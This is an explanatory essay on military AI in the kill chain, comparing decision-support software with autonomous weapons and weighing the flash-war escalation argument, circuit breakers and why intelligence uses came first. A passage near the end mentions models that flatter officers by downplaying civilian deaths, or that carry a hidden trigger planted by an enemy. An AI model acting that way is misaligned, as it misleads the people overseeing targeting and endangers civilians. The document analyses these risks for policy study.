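# Military AI in intelligence and targeting support, and what it means for fears of a flash war

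## The kill chain, decision support and autonomous weapons

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone video and satellite pictures, search intercepted messages, propose targets, plan operations and manage supplies. Some weapons also use it to recognise their targets, and a few can select a target without human approval. Diplomats have concentrated on these autonomous weapons. States have discussed them under a United Nations arms convention for more than a decade, whereas interest in software that helps people choose targets grew largely out of reports from Gaza and Ukraine, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

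The word "AI" covers so many kinds of military system that it can mislead. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) go through the military uses one by one and argue that an objection to one kind of system often does not hold for another. A program that labels tanks in photographs and a drone that dives at a tank may run the same image-recognition model, but the labelling program harms nobody until a person acts on the label. It therefore helps to identify at which stage of an attack the software is used.

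### One strike in six steps

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The version in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. One possible target is a truck-mounted missile launcher that hides in woodland, drives out to fire, and leaves before anyone can hit back.

Finding the launcher means noticing that it is there. Analysts used to do this by looking at photographs or watching video feeds until something looked wrong. Computer vision, software that detects and labels objects in images or video, can now search the feeds and mark anything that resembles a launcher. Other models analyse radar, sound, heat and radio traffic. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir that combines many such sources and, according to the company, alerts users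 when the data meet a condition they have set. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says such software saves up to 90 percent of the time analysts spend spotting enemy positions and equipment in imagery. However, the ministry is promoting its own programmes, and the figure does not measure how often the software is wrong.

Fixing the launcher means getting its exact coordinates and confirming that it is a launcher, not a decoy or a lorry carrying pipes. An analyst would compare the picture with a map and ask for a second look from another aircraft. Software can match one detection against other feeds and attach the coordinates almost at once, although a second sensor adds little if a decoy looks like a launcher on both.

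Once the launcher starts to move, someone has to track it through tree cover and shift changes, and hand over the tracking when the drone returns to base. Video-analysis software can follow the vehicle continuously, so the operator only has to step in when the software loses sight of it.

The step called "target" consists of choosing how to attack a target that has already been identified. Staff officers used to work out by telephone and on paper which aircraft, battery or drone was in range, what ammunition it had and who else was near the launcher. Software can rank several targets by priority and suggest a weapon for each. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. They also mention commentators who hope that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure around a target.

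In the six-step kill chain, the decision to use force comes between "target" and "engage", when a commander approves or refuses the attack, but it is not listed as a step of its own. Nearly everything in the dispute over military AI depends on whether the software works before or after that decision, and whether a commander still makes it.

To engage the launcher, a gun crew fires at its coordinates or a pilot flies a drone into it. An ordinary artillery shell needs no AI. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link on the way in, the drone may need onboard AI to steer it over the last stretch of the flight, a task called terminal guidance. An autonomous weapon also picks the target.

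After the strike, an analyst assesses the result by comparing pictures from before and after and judging whether the burning vehicle is the launcher. Software can make the same comparison and flag the damage. A mistake means a second strike on a wreck or a working launcher left in the woods.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine estimates that coordinating fire by hand, from an observer's first sighting to the first shot, could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, by which time the target launcher would be gone. The ministry thinks AI helps mainly by shortening each step, without replacing any of them. A commander can use the minutes saved to check the target again or to shoot sooner, and the software does not determine which.

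### Decision support, autonomy and the loop

A decision-support system analyses data and gives people information or advice, but they decide whether to use force. Its output may be a description (there is a vehicle here), a forecast (it will probably head north) or a recommendation (attack it, with this weapon). Target nomination means putting something forward as a possible target for approval. Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, made them much better at processing images and speech, but also harder to inspect when they go wrong.

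The definition of autonomous weapons most widely used in public debate comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting here means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The definition does not mention AI, and a simple machine could meet it. Blanchard and Bruun observe that landmines sometimes count as autonomous weapons, though the directive excludes mines.

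The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets an operator has selected. These weapons may still automatically detect and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer themselves to the target at the end.

People outside the Pentagon more often talk about a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a human supervisor stops it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the two vocabularies roughly as follows, here with the launcher as the example.

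| Category in the directive | Who or what selects the target | Common phrase | The launcher strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Human in the loop | An officer marks the launcher and a missile homes on it |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon, while a person can stop it | Human on the loop | A drone searches the wood and attacks unless its supervisor aborts |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | Human out of the loop | A drone searches the wood and attacks with no link to anyone |

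US policy does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not use it either. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but there is no agreed definition of "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. On paper, Ukraine's rule is stricter, since it reserves the final decision to engage for a person.

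The table has no row for target-listing software at a headquarters because the directive covers only weapon systems. It doesn't apply to a program that ranks possible targets on an analyst's screen, but it does apply to the same ranking function inside a missile battery's controls.

Blanchard and Bruun set the two technologies side by side using a broader model of targeting with four phases: setting goals, developing target lists, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase. Decision support can reach into all four, though the authors regard its use for setting overall goals as more aspiration than practice so far. (The model does not line up neatly with the kill chain. For a fleeting target such as the launcher, everything from find to engage may happen inside the third phase.)

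Errors in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems do damage in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a launcher attacks the bus unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills people only if somebody believes the output and acts on it. Designers can limit an autonomous weapon beforehand by type of target, area and duration, and can give a supervisor a way to shut it off. With decision support, the safeguard is a user who can question and reject the output. That safeguard is weak where there is strong automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

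### Two cases on the border

Suppose an officer sees the launcher on a screen, marks it and orders a missile strike. The missile flies for several minutes, switches on its nose sensor near the expected position, and homes on the vehicle it detects there. Nobody confirms that this is the same vehicle. Under the directive the missile is still semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the sensor will pick up only what the operator selected. The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile. If they fire the same missile at a wood where launchers often hide, in case one is there, the missile selects the target, not the operator.

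Groups of targets make this harder. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model." Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether anyone selected the lone tank that a drone then finds.

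In the other case, which starts from decision support, targeting software lists forty vehicles as probable launchers, and an officer approves all forty in a minute without opening a single image. A human was formally in the loop for every attack, but the software in effect chose the targets. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person can be reduced to a "passive approver" in this way. Some differences from an autonomous weapon remain. Nothing fires until somebody acts, a superior can order the officer to slow down, and the decision can be traced to a named person afterwards. How much these differences matter depends mostly on how long the officer has and what happens to officers who say no. Careful reading doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a firefight in Afghanistan in which every report pointed to the same wrong place.

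Some systems can be switched from human to autonomous control. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator launches the interceptor, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. The Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself under an operator's supervision, according to its maker, Anduril. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A list of what weapons are technically able to do will therefore overstate how often they act alone, while a list of official policies could understate it.

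There is pressure to change what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons should itself count, because the directive's test concerns who selects and engages targets and has no obvious reason to cover only the munition. The proposal would still cover only software able to do both without an operator. The paper says such software will "soon" work that way, which implies that most of it does not yet. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no revised text had appeared by early December. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

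### Two claims that are easy to run together

A flash war is fighting that starts or grows because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. People who warn about it usually describe autonomous weapons on both sides returning each other's fire before any commander has understood the first shot.

A common reply to fears of a flash war is that armed forces use AI mostly before the decision to fire, to find, fix, track and choose among targets, and much less in weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Some people infer from this that the fears were misdirected.

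The claim that military AI is concentrated in intelligence and targeting support can be tested against evidence, but the result may depend on whether one counts money, systems, attacks or deaths. Public information is also incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI, inside autonomous weapons. That supports the claim only slightly, because a drone can recognise a vehicle with a far smaller model, and frontier models may be in use without the public knowing.

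The inference also requires the doubtful premise that the danger of runaway escalation depends on how much of a military's AI is in its weapons. Suppose a navy has 100 AI systems, of which 99 read imagery and one controls a ship's missiles, set to fire by itself in a disputed strait. The descriptive claim is true of that navy, but the one ship could still start the exchange that the warnings describe.

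Decision support can also create the risk of a flash war without any autonomous weapons. If software on both sides cuts the time between detection and a proposed strike from twenty minutes to one, people may approve every attack and still have very little time to notice that they are responding to a mistake. Those who warned of a flash war would then have been right about the loss of time but wrong to attribute it to autonomous weapons. Wood and colleagues point to earlier research on uses of decision support that may be destabilising in this way.

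The reverse is also possible. A military might own thousands of autonomous weapons but use them only to shoot down incoming rockets over its own bases, where a false alarm wastes an interceptor and does little other harm. That would cast doubt on the descriptive claim, but the reassuring conclusion about flash wars might still hold. "Misdirected" also has two meanings that call for different responses: that the danger is small, or that it is real but lies earlier in the kill chain, in the software people use to identify what they are looking at.

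## The flash-war argument and where automation can escalate a conflict

People who warn of a flash war usually start from the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the fall to a program that sold a large holding in 20 minutes, when such a sale would normally take hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the selling and to each other, and prices collapsed before people could step in.

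*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applied the lesson of the crash to weapons. Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons. He acknowledges that the regulators' account is disputed, and that in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. He relies only on the point most analyses agree on, that automated trading made the crash worse.

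### How the argument works

Scharre begins with how much damage a malfunctioning weapon can do before someone stops it. He compares weapons that attack enemy radars and supposes that a flaw makes them mistake friendly radars for hostile ones. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target, and the pilot can choose not to fire another. The Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them, stays up for more than two and a half hours, and its crew may be unable to call it back. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out.

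A software flaw in one weapon would probably be in every weapon of that type, because they all run copies of the same code. When eight US F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

More testing would help, but Scharre doubts that it could remove the danger. He relies on normal-accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways the designers did not foresee. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one part affects the next with little slack, the faults spread before anyone can react. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable in the long run. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a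 leaking seal set off a chain of failures within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open.

The risk grows with the number of encounters. A weapon that wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 encounters could make hundreds of mistaken attacks in a big air campaign, which can involve millions of encounters. The best counterexample is the US Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 boats to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme and, up to the time of Scharre's report, had lost none of the boats certified under it. Scharre thinks few other military communities could match that discipline, let alone every army that might buy autonomous weapons.

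In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer extend the argument from one side's weapons to the interaction between two sides' weapons. They imagine a crisis in which two states have swarms of armed drones close to each other. The software must respond to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm could mistake sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket flame and fire, and the other could fire back. Neither army could have rehearsed this, because neither would have had the other's software to practise against.

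Programs can interact badly even when each one works as intended. Altmann and Sauer recall two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs kept responding to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Each program was presumably following its owner's instructions. One of the sellers eventually noticed the price, and nobody bought the book.

The obvious remedy is to keep weapons slow enough for people to supervise, but this is a military disadvantage because a remotely controlled drone, unlike an autonomous one, has to wait for its operator's commands. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States did not intend to delegate lethal decisions to machines but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on the problem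 since the 2010s, bases his analysis on the same two features, greater speed and less human control. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he adds that fighting at machine speed can mean losing faster. This matters most between nuclear powers, because a government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on the first warning of an attack.

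During the 2010 flash crash, an authority could stop the crash by suspending trading, but war, as Scharre puts it, has no arbiter to call "time out".

The analogy is good evidence that competing programs can produce an outcome nobody chose, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in war. Trading programs interact all day in the same market and can place another order almost for free, whereas weapons have to come within range of each other, take time to fly, and run out. However, a missile strike can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

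### What a flash war requires

In its full form, the argument needs several things to be true together:

- Both sides have weapons that can select and attack the other's forces without approval, and commanders have switched that mode on.
- The opposing weapons are close enough to detect and hit each other.
- Something sets off the first shot, such as a false alarm, a malfunction or a small provocation.
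- Each reply gives the other side's software a reason to fire again, with at least as much force.
- The exchange outruns the people who could stop it, and no built-in limit on time, area or ammunition ends it first.

The first condition matters most. Altmann and Sauer write that the escalation mechanisms they describe "would not take effect" against an adversary without autonomous weapons. Weapons that only shoot down incoming rockets and missiles usually do not meet the fourth condition, because they give the other side no new attack to respond to.

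Automation on one side can still start a war. Scharre's example is an armed autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis. It might attack a legitimate military target when its commanders wanted no shooting at all. They would in effect have let the drone decide whether to begin hostilities. The victims would then take minutes, hours or days to decide how to respond. The resulting accidental war would move at human speed, but it could be just as deadly as a flash war.

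### Errors at each step of the kill chain

Errors in decision support can escalate a conflict too. Hoffman and Kim (2023), in a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe three possible routes. Escalation can be accidental, when an operation that uses AI, or interferes with the enemy's AI, has effects its planners did not foresee. It can be inadvertent, when leaders act on bad information from software. It can also be deliberate, when leaders discover that an enemy has compromised one of their own AI systems, fear that important weapons will soon be useless, and escalate while they still can. The last two routes do not require an autonomous weapon.

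Take the truck-mounted missile launcher in the wood again, this time during a crisis between two hostile states.

**Find.** The software can report preparations for an attack where there are none. Launchers leave the wood to fire, but also to train or to hide somewhere safer. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, gives the similar case of a decision-support system that mistakes a routine troop movement for a hostile act and prompts an aggressive response. Errors are especially hard to rule out when the event is rare. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that a program for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated data because there have been hardly any real attacks. He also argues that better software at this step could make a crisis safer, because a good detector would spot a launch sooner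 and give leaders more time to think.

A mistake at the fix stage about where the launcher is, or whose it is, can widen a war. Coordinates that are a few kilometres out may put the strike across a border. The crew may belong to an ally that has so far stayed out of the fighting. If the software labels a nuclear-armed launcher as conventional, the officers who approve the strike may not realise that the enemy will see it as an attack on its nuclear forces.

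Tracking software that works well may raise the risk of escalation, because a state whose mobile launchers are under constant watch may fear losing them all in a first strike and be tempted to use them early. Horowitz thinks this danger is easy to exaggerate, because an attacker would have to follow every launcher at once and hit them all before any moved. The drones that do the tracking are also tempting targets. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, describes how Iran shot down an uncrewed US Global Hawk in 2019. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it with less than an hour to go, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. The article argues that Iran was tempted to shoot because the aircraft had no pilot. But because no pilot had died, the strike may also have been easier to cancel, and the article itself cites research by Erik Lin-Greenberg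 in which participants retaliated less strongly for a lost drone than for a crewed aircraft.

**Target.** A program that compares ways to attack the launcher may rank them by their chance of military success and leave out how the enemy government will react. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Choosing the best move in each battle can likewise lead to a larger war that neither side wanted. Even if everything in the list of options is true, it can also steer a commander toward a strike by including five ways to strike and no option to wait or send a warning.

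The decision to use force comes next, and a commander with little time may simply take the first option. Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine software reporting Russian tanks in the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land connecting Poland to the Baltic states. With minutes to respond, a commander could not check the report properly or go through the existing plans, and might rely entirely on the software.

Johnson's "2030 Flash War" scenario combines several of these mistakes. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an autonomous Chinese vessel. China's command software classifies the collision as deliberate and recommends sending drones and readying missile defences. Taiwan's systems classify those moves as aggression, which triggers the automatic deployment of coastal missile batteries. Within 48 hours the conflict reaches a limited nuclear exchange. Johnson presents the story as fiction, and it shows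 only that such a chain is conceivable. It also unfolds far more slowly than a flash crash. Two days leave room for dozens of human decisions, so the scenario requires leaders on both sides to keep accepting their software's advice.

**Engage.** If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong vehicle or at the wrong moment, the other side must guess whether it malfunctioned. That is hard to judge, and it is even harder for the attacking government to convince them that it did, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. A weapon aimed by an operator can still go astray, but the operator can hold back the next one. If a fleet of autonomous weapons shares the same flaw, the other side will see many simultaneous attacks, which look much more deliberate.

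If software assessing a strike wrongly concludes that the targeted launcher survived, officers may order another strike, which the enemy may take for a new round of fighting. If it overestimates the damage from an enemy attack, they may retaliate for losses they did not suffer. These conclusions feed into the next search for targets, so an error can pass through the kill chain more than once and look better supported each time.

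A flash war in the strict sense can happen only through the engage step, the only step at which a machine can use force on its own, but inadvertent escalation can begin at any of the six. Hoffman and Kim therefore advise using AI for narrow questions and leaving the enemy's intentions to human judgment. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a fairly narrow question, but whether it has come out of the woods to attack is a question about intent. A program that reports "attack preparations" combines an identification with a judgment of intent.

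### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose leaders need 10 minutes to learn of an exchange of fire, understand it and order their forces to stop. Until then, the two sides take turns striking back, each time with 20 percent more force than the strike before. After *n* replies, the latest strike is 1.2<sup>*n*</sup> times as strong as the first. In this example, only the time between replies varies.

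| Time between replies | Replies in 10 minutes | Strength of the last strike (first strike = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1.44 |
| 1 minute | 10 | About 6 |
| 2 seconds | 300 | Limited only by stocks |

The 24-digit number that the formula gives for 300 replies has no physical meaning. If the first strike used 10 munitions and the two sides had 10,000 between them, they would run out in about a minute, nine minutes before their leaders finished deliberating.

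The first two rows don't require autonomous weapons. Even if people approved every strike, cutting their time from five minutes to one would raise the final strike from 1.44 to about 6 times the first. Faster human approval therefore takes a conflict part of the way towards a flash war. It also makes the approval less useful. Scharre mentions that people can improve on a chess computer's play when they have plenty of time, but add nothing, and may introduce errors, when they have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move.

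The result depends heavily on the 20 percent increase. If each reply were instead 20 percent weaker than the last, the strikes would fall to about a tenth of their original strength after ten replies, and faster replies would end the fighting sooner. Speed accelerates either escalation or de-escalation, whichever is already under way. People who approve strikes can change the direction by answering with less force or not at all, while autonomous weapons will follow the rule their designers gave them. That is a strong reason to keep people in the loop even when they have only a minute to decide.

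The 10 minutes could also change. If better software helped leaders understand the situation in five minutes, one-minute replies would multiply the force by about 2.5 instead of 6. The same technology can therefore speed up both the exchange and the effort to stop it, and much depends on whether a military gives it first to gun crews or to the people who can call a ceasefire.

### Circuit breakers for war

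Stock exchanges responded to crashes with circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast. They introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of 1987 and added breakers for individual shares after 2010. On one day in August 2015, the breakers for individual shares tripped more than 1,000 times. Breakers give people time to examine a sudden fall, though they do not prevent it.

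Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a similar circuit breaker for war. Brown commands a US Army battalion, Gould used to analyse investments, and Hamilton is a former bond trader and artilleryman. Their breaker would monitor an "escalation metric" that might combine the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would oblige states to build it into all military AI, including decision support. If fighting grew too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action on every side but leave surveillance running so that commanders could see what was happening.

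The authors concede that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying just below the threshold. They answer that the metric could account for subtler aggression and that defenders could keep a right to respond in proportion. They add that a small defeat may be better than a large war, though the defender might well disagree.

Enforcement looks like the harder problem. An exchange can halt everyone's trading at once, but each army would control its own circuit breaker and have good reason to disable it secretly. Altmann and Sauer discuss the same difficulty with a ban on autonomous weapons. No state would let foreign inspectors read its weapons' software, and even if one did, it could change the code back minutes after they left. They suggest tamper-proof recorders that would let investigators check afterwards whether a person had controlled an attack. That might deter cheating, but the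 check would come too late to stop a war that lasted only minutes.

Scharre proposes instead that a person approve each engagement, so that one mistake doesn't lead straight to the next. An army can adopt this without a treaty, although it may worry that its opponent won't. Armies can also decide in advance what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operators. It could attack only targets that people have already approved, attack those targets and also defend itself, or keep choosing new targets. This choice matters because jamming is likely to be heaviest when a crisis is turning into a war.

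Other proposals are meant to make false alarms easier to clear up. In 2021 CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works, examined measures such as sharing information about AI-enabled systems and notifying other states about them. Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Cold War arrangement for handling dangerous encounters between US and Soviet ships. Such an agreement would help a government that has time to consult the other side, but it would not help once two swarms are already firing.

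### Did the debate neglect decision support?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision support has escaped scrutiny because people assume it leaves human judgment intact. In their view, the software shapes the decision before anyone makes it. They wrote the memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy after US forces used such systems in Iran. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support, name a person responsible for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and have operators review every such target carefully.

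They also list ways the most capable models might fail. A model might tell officers what they want to hear and play down the likely civilian deaths, or an enemy might tamper with it so that it behaves normally until a particular signal appears. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, which justifies testing for them, but the experiments do not show how often they occur in military use.

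Brown, Gould and Hamilton make a related criticism of the flash-war idea. They argue that requiring a human decision may only delay escalation if commanders on both sides follow software that reacts to the other side's software. They point out that people made the 2010 crash worse by joining in the selling. In Johnson's April 2025 scenarios, much of the danger also comes from command systems that recommend what to do.

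The early warnings can be defended as conditional forecasts. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and Altmann and Sauer wrote a year later that they were "not yet operational". Both works described what could happen if states built and deployed such weapons, and Altmann and Sauer wanted a ban to prevent that. If armed forces still use AI mainly for intelligence, the forecasts remain untested. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours that large-scale machine warfare might be several decades away and that most drones in Ukraine were under remote control.

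This defence succeeds, but it leaves a forecast that may take decades to test. Such a forecast gives little guidance about which present danger deserves attention first, and almost no evidence from current wars could refute it. It is more useful if its conditions are stated separately, because people can then check whether each is closer to being met. They can count autonomous weapons and track how near to each other opposing forces deploy them, what the weapons are allowed to attack and how long a supervisor has to stop them.

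The warning about autonomous weapons persists. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation among the risks of AI-powered weapons, along with poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings and weaker human oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that having a human on the loop fails under realistic conditions because people trust the machine too much and have too little time. Both problems also apply to an officer approving targets on a screen, so the newer warnings about weapons and decision support largely describe the same weakness in human supervision.

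Horowitz is more sceptical in his 2026 article, which is mainly about nuclear weapons. He observes that many predictions of disaster assume armed forces will adopt unreliable systems and give up control, although commanders generally want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open. He expects the danger to be greatest while people trust a technology too much, and to fall once experience has corrected them. He says there is too little evidence yet to settle the question.

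The early writers also considered human error. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) named automation bias alongside machine speed as a cause of unintended escalation, and Scharre had warned in 2016 that operators who trust a system too much are in the loop "in name only". The criticism that these writers neglected human error applies more to their remedy than to their account of the causes. Scharre wanted a person to approve each attack to prevent runaway escalation, but decision support can weaken that safeguard even if a person still gives the approval.

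## Explanations of why militaries applied AI to intelligence first

People who forecast a flash war assume that armed forces will let many weapons fire by themselves. How likely this is depends on why so few weapons do so now. The obstacle may disappear within a few years if it is the price of chips, but it could last much longer if it is the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians.

Whether intelligence came first depends on what counts as AI. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes Safeguard, an early missile-defence system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave the go-ahead, the computer ran the battle mostly by itself. If Safeguard counts as AI, automated firing came decades before automated image analysis. The claim that intelligence came first is about machine learning.

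### King's interviews with insiders

Anthony King, a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter, defends that claim in an article, *Digital Targeting* (2024), and a book, *AI, Automation, and War* (2025). For the book, he spoke to people in armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies in the United States, Britain and Israel. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* gives their number as 123, while a review by Alnajar gives 126. King also read official AI strategies and compared them with what military units had done.

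King's article examines two cases. In Liverpool in late 2020, a British Army engineer brigade helped the city test people for COVID-19. The brigade combined health records, population density and traces of the virus in waste water to decide where to put its testing sites. It found that its first sites had favoured richer districts. In the second case, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped Ukraine find Russian targets in 2022. King interviewed the Liverpool officers and names them. For Ukraine he had to rely more on press reports and inference, because much of the targeting process remains secret.

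He concludes that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for planning, targeting and cyber operations, while people still command. He says the software becomes useful only when civilian programmers work alongside officers and keep adjusting it. He also expects AI to make individual strikes faster but campaigns slower, because troops who can be seen whenever they move will move less. That makes a quick victory less likely, but a slow campaign can still include a very fast exchange of fire, especially on its first day.

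The study is good evidence of how targeting software works inside a headquarters, but weaker evidence that such software matters more than autonomous weapons, because King chose two cases of data processing, and one of them had no human enemy. Insiders know things that outsiders cannot find out, but many have careers or contracts that depend on these systems, and they cannot discuss secret weapons. An officer who says that people make every decision may be describing the rule rather than what happens in practice. Alnajar points out that King's evidence from Gaza includes officers who had 20 seconds to confirm a target, yet King's book mentions automation bias only once and never applies it to such cases. King also has much less evidence from China. He looks only about five years ahead, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, so his conclusions are little help in predicting what cheaper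 hardware might do in the 2030s.

### More data than analysts could handle

The simplest explanation is that intelligence staff needed the help. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. But Maxar sells imagery, and nobody needs to study every picture of open sea, so the figure doesn't show how much useful work goes undone.

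Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before Maven, 97 percent of the time went on gathering data and only 3 percent on analysing it. Software that labels vehicles helps with Maxar's problem but does little for Cukor's, which requires compatible file formats and a shared map. Some of what people credit to AI is therefore ordinary data integration.

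The Pentagon had wanted this kind of help for decades, so need alone cannot explain the timing. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* traces the Pentagon's interest in AI and automated data processing for command back to the 1960s. In the 1980s, the Pentagon's research agency began a ten-year effort that included AI for managing battles. According to Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), early AI was good at formulas but bad at images, and neural networks, which later proved good at images, needed more computing power than anyone had. When that power arrived, image recognition became one of the things software did best, and intelligence agencies had a huge backlog of images.

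### Cheap predictions and difficult judgments

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay turned this idea of fit into a theory in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable in order to destroy the launcher. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and judgment more valuable. If software finds 100 possible launchers a day instead of ten, someone has to decide what to do about the other 90.

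A machine can take over the whole decision if people can write the judgment down in advance (if X, do Y) and have enough data to recognise X. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay sorted military tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
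| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

The table explains why AI in intelligence took the form of decision support, but not why intelligence came first. If armed forces had chosen tasks only by how well they suited AI, they should have started with spare parts and payroll. In an interview that OODA Loop quotes, Lindsay said that people excited or frightened by killer robots should be looking at personnel systems, logistics and repairs instead. But Maven began with drone video, and the shortage of analysts explains this better than the task's suitability for AI.

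Goldfarb and Lindsay also use the theory to question forecasts of war at machine speed. They expect an enemy who faces a good prediction machine to change the problem, for instance by feeding the machine false data. Lindsay adds an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas made in 1985, after resigning from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Programmers normally fix military software in the field, but they could not do so in a battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

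These are strong reasons to expect autonomous weapons to work badly, but much weaker reasons to expect that nobody will use them. A flash war could start because the weapons worked badly.

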